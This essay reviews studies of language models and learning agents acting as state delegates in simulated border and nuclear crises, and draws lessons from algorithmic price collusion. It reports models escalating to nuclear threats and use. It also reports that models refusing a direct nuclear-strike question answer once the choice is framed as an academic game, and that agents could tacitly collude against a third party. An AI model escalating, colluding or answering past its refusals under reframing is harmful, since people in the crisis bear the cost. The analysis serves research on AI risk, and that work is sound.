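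Suppose that in the border game each peaceful period pays 3, the discount factor δ is 0.9, a war ends all further payoffs, and peace will last if the first period is peaceful. If the rival attacks at once with probability p, doing nothing is worth 30(1 − p) + p, and attacking is worth 4(1 − p) + 2p. Doing nothing is better unless p is above about 96%. An agent that expects the game to be short, or cares little about later periods, would attack at a much lower value of p.

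When the agents knew the number of periods, every game ended in war. Chupilkin interprets this as the usual unravelling of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known end, and the same argument appeared in several models' private reasoning. But the argument doesn't necessarily apply to a game that ends when an agent attacks.

Suppose again that undiscounted payoffs add up and stop after a war. If both sides expect to attack in the tenth period and the rival waits in the ninth, an agent earns 3 and then 2 by waiting, or 4 and nothing more by attacking, so waiting is better. Nine peaceful periods followed by war in the tenth is therefore an equilibrium, worth 29 to each side, compared with 2 each if both attack in the first period. Yet 60 of the 80 games ended in the first period, and only one lasted until the tenth.

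The unravelling argument does hold if only the final outcome counts. A prompt that ranks outcomes without specifying how to add them up can be read this way, or as also giving value to the peaceful periods before the end. The models may have followed the final-outcome reading, or they may have reproduced an argument learned from texts about the ordinary repeated game. The war rate alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

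It is also unclear how much the messages themselves reduced wars. Agents could read each other's messages only from the second period on, but the drop in wars came in the first period, when 33 of 80 games with messages ended in war, compared with 51 of 80 without. The prospect of communicating, or the wording of a prompt that mentioned it, must have caused that drop. Later messages may have helped to keep the peace, though hardly any games without messages ended in war after the first period either.

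Chupilkin does not claim that the results carry over to states, and presents the method mainly as a way to explore theories of conflict.

### Different answers from the same model

War rates differ so much between models that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. Across Chupilkin's four conditions, 96.3% of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 32.5% of Claude Sonnet's. Sonnet started no wars in the two-agent games of unknown length, with or without messages, but attacked in every game of known length.

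The models ranked differently in Payne's open-ended games, where Claude was the model that escalated relentlessly and GPT-5.2 the one that held back. The two studies used different versions of OpenAI's model, and possibly of Claude. Even so, a defence ministry that chose the company whose model was most peaceful in one study would have chosen one of the most aggressive in the other.

Jensen and colleagues tested variation more systematically, using single questions instead of games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those, a model advises a nuclear-armed state and chooses among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and the use of nuclear weapons. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, with the options in random order.

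The share of answers that chose one of the two nuclear options, threat or use, ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers chose threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58%. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices for three models.

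A low rate of nuclear use per decision can still lead to nuclear use in many games, so these figures may be closer to Payne's than they seem. His games averaged about 16 turns, or about 30 decisions between the two sides. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 44% of such games would include it. Real decisions are not independent, since one side's strike changes the situation the other faces. Payne's scoring also raises his rate.

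Models often changed their answers when asked the same question again, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Jensen and colleagues also cite Shrivastava and colleagues, who found that rewording or rerunning a prompt in a military crisis simulation changed the models' decisions. A state that tested its delegate only once would learn little about what the delegate would do next time.

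*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same history of a crisis up to the tenth round and changed only the language of the prompt. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The game made a strike attractive, since only one side had nuclear weapons and launching them won the game.

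In the same study, several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models played when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A refusal in ordinary conversation is therefore poor evidence of what a model would do inside a command system that describes the choice as a pressure level from 0 to 10.

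There is less evidence on how models compare with people. Jensen and colleagues report that Lamparth and colleagues (2024) simulated a crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options and found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. The models' responses also changed with the scenario.

### Objectives, menus and adjudicators

The text that models learn from may be one source of this escalation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) quotes the analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who argue that this text is full of coercive strategy and deterrence theory but contains relatively little reasoning about de-escalation. Writers on nuclear strategy do spend far more time on how wars might start than on the long periods when none did.

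League and Dawson suspect that the games are responsible instead. They had language models lead two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a long-disputed border. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second version, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations.

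In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. The new objective apparently led to war, whereas the extra weapons had not. Under this instruction, Red could no longer treat an unresolved dispute as an acceptable result, although many real border crises end that way.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they cannot tell from their results whether training text or game objectives are the cause. The set-ups also differed: Payne's players had stated goals and chose moves from a menu, while League and Dawson's at first had neither. A menu may matter by itself, because it lists a nuclear strike beside a diplomatic protest every turn, whereas a player that writes its own moves has to produce that option unprompted.

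When players can make free-form moves, someone has to decide what each move achieves, and those decisions also influence the game. League and Dawson list adjudicators among the factors that vary between human wargames and are hard to control. If an adjudicator rules that a nuclear strike turned the attacker's allies against it, the players have a reason to stop. Payne replaced the adjudicator with a formula, which treats every game alike but always rewards the higher rung.

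A high rate of nuclear use in a simulated crisis could come from the model, the stated objective, the menu of options or the rule for deciding who gains. An experiment could separate these influences by running the same crisis with and without an objective, with and without a menu, and under more than one scoring rule. League and Dawson call for experiments of this kind, with enough repetitions for statistical tests, but they have not yet been run.

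## Which market findings carry over to military crises

Most of the evidence that learning algorithms settle into a joint pattern of behavior comes from markets. For military crises, Horowitz writes that researchers lack the evidence to assess empirically how AI affects strategic stability, meaning whether rivals feel pressure to strike first. He adds that AI could plausibly strengthen or weaken stability, since the risks that could speed up escalation might also make leaders more careful about what they delegate to an algorithm. The market findings apply only to crises that share the features that produced them.

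### The argument for restraint

The optimistic argument has five premises:

1. Rivals meet often, so each has a future to lose.
2. They see each other's moves, so each can answer an offence.
3. Both gain from mutual restraint.
4. Learners discover how to keep it.
5. They go on keeping it after deployment.

Calvano and colleagues built the first three into their market, and the high prices their learners reached are the main evidence for the fourth.

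Rival armed forces often meet below the level of war. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists the India–Pakistan and China–India borders, the South China Sea, the Black Sea and Syria as places where they regularly interact. Frequent contact gives each side reason to care about the next round, which helps deterrence, but learning needs far more contact. In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (2021), Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learners that typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on a strategy. At one round an hour, 300,000 rounds would take 34 years. Rounds of jamming or cyber attack might last only a second, which would cut this to three and a half days. Even then, encounters that bring two states close to war would remain rare.

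Rivals' moves are harder to observe in a military crisis than in the German petrol market, where stations must report every price change. States hide many of their moves, and even a visible move may not reveal who intended it. CNAS points out that if an autonomous system fires on a country's troops, that country may not know whether the shots were a deliberate signal or an accident.

Both sides usually gain from avoiding war, but the stakes differ from those in a market. In Calzolari and colleagues' simulation, each firm earns 11,250 if the two share the monopoly output and 10,000 if they compete, so failing to cooperate costs each firm 11%. At the border, the same failure lowers each side's payoff from 3 to 2 in the prisoner's dilemma and from 3 to −10 in chicken. Two firms that undercut each other end up with ordinary competition, which both can survive. Pricing studies are therefore better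 evidence about harassment that both states can bear than about confrontations that could become wars.

Whether learners learn restraint also depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, they sometimes do if they can remember past play, place enough weight on future rewards, and the payoffs are favourable. In chicken, ordinary learners tend to settle into a pattern where one side presses and the other yields.

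The premise about deployment is the weakest. High prices collapse when frozen pricing agents meet partners from other training runs, and a state's delegate will meet that kind of partner. When Calzolari and colleagues gave their agents new partners, with exploration switched off but learning left on, the profit gain fell from 75% to about 40%, then rose above 60% within a few thousand rounds. Restraint might recover in the same way at a border, but 3,000 hourly rounds last four months. A firm loses some profit while its software adjusts, whereas two states could spend those months in clashes, any of which might lead to war.

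### Punishment without an offence

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how rivals can cooperate when neither sees what the other does. In their model, firms choose how much to produce and observe only the market price, which falls if a rival overproduces or if demand is weak. The firms restrict output until the price drops below a trigger level, then all produce at the competitive level for a fixed time before restricting output again.

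In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, so every price war follows a fall in demand. The firms know this but fight the price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, each would gain by overproducing and cooperation would end. In an example with figures close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks.

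The same calculation works for the border's prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two delegates see only a shared alarm. It sounds with probability d after a round in which one side pressed, and with probability f after a round in which both held back. After an alarm both press for k rounds, earning 2 each, and then return to restraint. Peace lasts 1/f rounds on average and pays one unit more than punishment, so a delegate that holds back averages

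2 + 1/(1 + kf)

per round. A delegate that presses in every peaceful round earns two units more than in punishment but sets off more alarms, and averages 2 + 2/(1 + kd). If both sides are very patient, holding back is at least as good when

k(d − 2f) ≥ 1.

If the delegates detect an offence with probability d = 0.6 and the chance of a false alarm in a round without an offence is f = 0.01, two rounds of punishment are enough to deter offences, and the delegates press in about 2% of all rounds. If f rises to 0.15, punishment must last four rounds, and the delegates press in more than a third of all rounds even though neither ever commits an offence. Once f reaches half of d, punishment cannot deter offences, however long it lasts.

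Ambiguity weakens punishment more in chicken. The punishment described earlier makes the offender yield, so both sides must know who offended. If they don't, the punishment has to treat both sides alike, and the only single-round equilibrium that does so has each side pressing at random one time in twelve. This lowers each side's payoff by only about 0.17 a round compared with restraint, so with the more reliable alarm the punishment would have to last 12 rounds to deter an offence. Each 12-round punishment carries an 8% chance of at least one collision.

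Calzolari and colleagues placed their learners in a version of Green and Porter's market, where demand was randomly high or low. The learners reached 76% of the extra profit available from collusion when they could not see each other's output, compared with 80% when they could. With wider swings in demand, the figures were 72% and 84%. On average, the learners responded to a low price by raising output, whether a rival or weak demand had caused it.

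The algorithms remembered only one round, so they could not count how long a punishment had lasted. On average, they got around this by making each round of punishment milder than the one before until output was back to normal, though individual pairs varied a great deal. Ambiguous moves therefore weakened cooperation in the market but did not prevent it.

Both models require everyone to see the same signal, but states facing each other across a border do not. Firms that observe the same market price start and end a price war together, whereas two states rely on separate sensors. If only one side's sensors raise an alarm, its punishment looks like an unprovoked attack to the other side, which may begin its own punishment just as the first one ends. This is an inference from the model, since Calzolari and colleagues gave both learners the same price.

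Green and Porter's logic also requires a punishment mild enough that the players can tolerate its being carried out by mistake. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported an incoming American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system.

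### The argument for escalation

Weak premises in the argument for restraint do not make learners aggressive, since two delegates that fail to coordinate might simply leave each other alone. The pessimistic argument has four premises of its own:

1. States reward their delegates for winning.
2. States train them apart from the real rival.
3. The delegates misread noisy signals.
4. The delegates rarely experience the worst outcome in training.

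Military simulations normally reward learners for winning, and the battle has usually begun before the learner's first move. CNAS notes that AI dogfighting agents adopted different tactics from human pilots because they could take greater risks with themselves. At a border, a state could reward a learner for quiet hours instead of victory. People understand an order such as CNAS's example, "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but a learner's designer has to express both goals as numbers, and the balance between them is hard to set.

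Rival states would almost certainly train their delegates separately rather than let them practise together. Chiodo and Müller (2025), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, describe a civilian parallel in self-driving cars, which have learned mostly from roads full of human drivers and only marginally from each other. One manufacturer also does not necessarily know what another has built. Two cars that are each safe alone may collide when they meet, because one veers left and the other right.

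Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, tested a similar problem with two language models. One had learned the American convention of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, the other an Indian convention of pulling to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both models had the same goal, so conflicting interests did not cause the failures.

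In chicken, training delegates separately could turn a lopsided peace into constant collisions. Two learners that train together settle who presses and who yields. If each state instead trains its delegate against its own practice partner, and the delegate is equally likely to learn either role, both delegates will press in a quarter of cases when they meet. Selection makes this more likely, because the pressing role earns 4 and the yielding role earns 1. A state that trains ten delegates and keeps the highest scorer will almost certainly keep one that presses, and if both states do this, both delegates will almost certainly press. This follows from the payoffs, but no experiment has yet tested it with military delegates.

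### A guess about the rival inside the simulator

A state that cannot train its delegate against the real rival needs a simulated one, which engineers have to build from intelligence reports, doctrine and guesswork. In chicken, a small error in the simulated rival can reverse what the delegate learns. Pressing earns more on average than holding back if the rival presses in less than about 8.3% of rounds. Suppose the simulated rival presses at random in 7% of rounds and the real one in 10%. In the simulator, pressing earns 3.02 on average and holding back 2.86, so the delegate learns to press. Against the real rival, it then earns an average of 2.6, when holding back would have earned 2.8, and it collides in one round out of ten.

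If both states train their delegates against a simulated rival that mostly gives way, both will deploy delegates that always press, and each will face a rival unlike the one it trained against. More training would not correct this mistake, because extra rounds only reinforce the best response to the wrong opponent.

The simulator also supplies the signals a delegate trains on. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that an AI system's performance often falls quickly in conditions outside its training data, including changes that people would consider irrelevant. They imagine a border patrol system that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. A delegate could also mistake a real attack for a warning and not retaliate, which would avoid immediate escalation but teach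 a learning rival that attacks go unanswered.

Learners may also see too little of the worst outcome. Suppose an ordinary clash at the border is worth 2 to each side, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but one clash in a thousand becomes a war worth −12,000. The average value of a clash is then

0.999 × 2 + 0.001 × (−12,000) ≈ −10,

so the two states are really playing chicken. A delegate that goes through 200 clashes in training has an 82% chance of never seeing a war. It would learn that clashes are worth 2 and that pressing always pays.

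Even if a delegate experienced a war, later clashes could erase the war's effect on its estimates. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight on later rounds, one war lowers the delegate's estimated payoff for clashing from 2 to about −1,198. After 68 clashes without a war, the estimate would be back above 1, the payoff for yielding.

This premise is the easiest for a designer to remove. A simulator can produce as many wars as its builders want, or assign every clash the average payoff of −10. But someone has to decide how often clashes become wars, and there is little data to guide that decision.

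### When a collision ends the game

Markets can recover from failures. Chiodo and Müller recount that on 6 May 2010, trading algorithms reacting to one another helped drive the main American share indices down by about 9%, and that the indices recovered almost completely, all within 36 minutes. Pricing agents likewise return to high prices after a price war. But every strategy that learners have used to sustain cooperation relies on later rounds, in which one side can punish and the other can return to restraint, and there may be no later rounds after a war.

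An outcome that ends the game also changes what a reward means. In a game that never ends, subtracting 4 from every payoff changes no decision, because every course of action loses the same amount. If a collision ends the game, the subtraction can reverse the delegate's choice. Take chicken with δ = 0.9 and a rival that always presses:

| Payoffs used in training | Yielding for ever | One collision, then nothing |
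|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −10 |
| Original minus 4 | −30 | −14 |

The delegate yields with the original payoffs but deliberately collides with the lower ones, because a war stops further losses. A designer could create this preference for war without noticing by giving each hour of a crisis a negative score, which seems natural. An earlier simulation of the prisoner's dilemma used payoffs from 0 down to −3, but this caused no problem because no outcome ended the game.

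### The risk from exploration

In chicken, a single exploratory press can start a war. Suppose one side always presses and the other has learned to yield but still explores in 1% of rounds, choosing at random between its two actions. Half of these choices are presses, so the two sides collide in 0.5% of rounds. Over 100 rounds, which take just over four days at one round an hour, the chance of at least one collision is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%.

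An engineer who monitored only the yielding side's average reward could easily miss this danger. Each collision lowers that side's reward by 11 (from 1 to −10), but collisions lower its average reward per round by only 0.055.

Mutual restraint is much safer at the same exploration rate, because the two sides collide only if both press in the same round. Over 100 rounds, the chance of that is about 0.25%. The chance that at least one side makes an unprovoked incursion in that time is still 63%, so restraint lasts only if the delegates can return to it afterward.

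Exploring less reduces the risk of a collision, but the algorithm also learns less. To cut the chance of a collision over 100 rounds to 1% in the lopsided pair, the yielding side could explore in no more than 0.02% of rounds. It would then press about once in 10,000 rounds, or once in 14 months, and would learn very little about whether pressing had become worthwhile.

Freezing the policy removes exploration. A frozen delegate that has learned to yield after its rival presses will do so every time, but its responses to other situations remain largely untested. If the rival's new government orders its forces to hold back, the delegate might attack. With a one-round memory, there are only four situations to check. With a ten-round memory there are 4¹⁰, more than a million, and a neural network that reads sensor data has far more.

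### Who pays when rivals coordinate

Cooperation between agents can be harmful in a market and welcome in a crisis. Hammond and colleagues class unwanted cooperation between AI systems as collusion, which usually harms someone else. They use "conflict" for outcomes that could have been better for one side without being worse for another. Two pricing agents that keep prices high make their customers pay more, while two border delegates that keep the peace prevent losses for both states and for people living near the border.

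Remedies for collusion can therefore make a crisis more dangerous. Calzolari and colleagues mention that regulators could prevent algorithmic collusion by suppressing information about rivals' prices or output. But Green and Porter's model, applied to two states, implies that better information helps them, because they punish each other less often over false alarms. Training a delegate not to retaliate, which helped curb collusion in one pricing simulation, would remove deterrence at the border.

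Restraint between two rivals can harm a third party. Green and Porter's example of a stable cartel is a market that firms have divided into territories, where any firm that sells in another's area faces quick retaliation. Two large states could reach a similar arrangement over disputed waters, with their patrols avoiding each other while both drive away a smaller claimant's fishing boats. The delegates could do this without an agreement, and if neither state's reward counts the smaller country's losses, nothing in training would discourage it. This is an inference from the market case. A defence ministry that measured success only by the number of clashes with its main rival would count this outcome as restraint.

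### Design choices that push either way

A state cannot choose the rival's delegate, but it can choose several things about its own.

| Choice | Can favour restraint | Can favour escalation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for mutual loss | Heavy penalty for collisions | Light penalty, or rounds scored as costs in a game that can end | Inference from payoffs |
| Training partners | Varied, including some that press and some that retaliate | Mostly partners that yield | Game simulations and inference |
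| Learning after deployment | Frozen: no random presses. Learning: can adapt to the real rival | Frozen: errors stay. Learning: explores, and the rival can shape it | Pricing simulations and arithmetic |
| Limits on actions | Both sides rule out the most dangerous moves | Only one side accepts limits, or limits make clashes cheap | One border case and inference |

A heavier penalty for collisions makes a delegate more cautious, but never completely cautious. If a collision is worth −L, pressing beats holding back when the rival presses less often than once in L + 2 rounds. Raising L from 10 to 998 lowers that threshold from one round in 12 to one in 1,000. The cautious delegate then gives way to almost any rival that presses occasionally, so a state that sets a realistic penalty for war may find that its delegate loses every confrontation with the delegate of a state that sets the penalty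 too low. The first state's government would then be tempted to lower its own penalty again.

Hammond and colleagues report that agents in simulated social dilemmas also cooperated more when their reward was changed in other ways, either to give more weight to the future or to penalize unequal outcomes. But Hammond and colleagues doubt that designers can always adjust agents' objectives, and they expect little from any remedy that requires independent, self-interested developers to adopt the same algorithm. A state can add a penalty for unequal outcomes only to its own delegate's reward, not to its rival's.

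The mix of training partners can matter as much as their variety. Suppose a delegate without memory trains against 20 partners in chicken, some of which always press while the rest always hold back. If one partner presses, the delegate meets pressing in 5% of rounds and learns to press, but if two do, it meets pressing in 10% and learns to hold back. A more capable delegate could learn to tell its partners apart, and would then press against those that hold back. To discourage that, the pool must also contain partners that hold back until someone presses and then retaliate. Training with a rotating set of partners favoured such strategies in one simulation of the prisoner's dilemma, though the main one, grim trigger, never stops retaliating, even after a false alarm.

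Calzolari and colleagues' method, which leaves learning on but turns exploration off, is an option between freezing a delegate and letting it keep learning in full. It avoids random presses and still lets the delegate adjust to a new partner. In the lopsided game of chicken, the yielding side would never press as long as its estimate for yielding stayed higher than its estimate for pressing. A rival could still steer it by choosing what it experiences. A frozen delegate cannot adapt when the rival buys new drones or changes its patrols, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues list gradual loss of performance after deployment among the problems of military AI.

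Limits on a delegate's actions work whatever the delegate has learned. CNAS suggests "rules of the road" for autonomous systems, markings that show how autonomous a vehicle is, and areas that such systems may not enter. A state could also restrict the delegate's random exploratory moves to holding back, which would prevent collisions caused by exploration without stopping all learning.

The China–India border offers some evidence on how limits work between human forces. Agreements there did not prevent the clashes of 2020, but CNAS judges that they probably reduced the number of deaths, since both sides generally avoided firearms. A ban on firearms might save lives without preventing clashes because it makes a clash less harmful, which moves the game from chicken towards the prisoner's dilemma, where each side has more reason to press. Limits that keep the two forces apart do not have this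 side effect.

A limit that only one side accepts can also invite pressure, because a rival that knows where a delegate may not press can safely press there. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, as a forum where states would share information about the learning systems they deploy. The forum could help a state tell an accident from an attack, but states might be unwilling to reveal how their delegates respond.

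Autonomous vehicles are useful partly because they can keep operating without a communications link, so engineers would have to build in any limits before deployment. CNAS warns that leaders who agree to a ceasefire may be unable to recall the vehicles for some time. Human forces had the same problem in the War of 1812, when British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans after negotiators had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not reached them.
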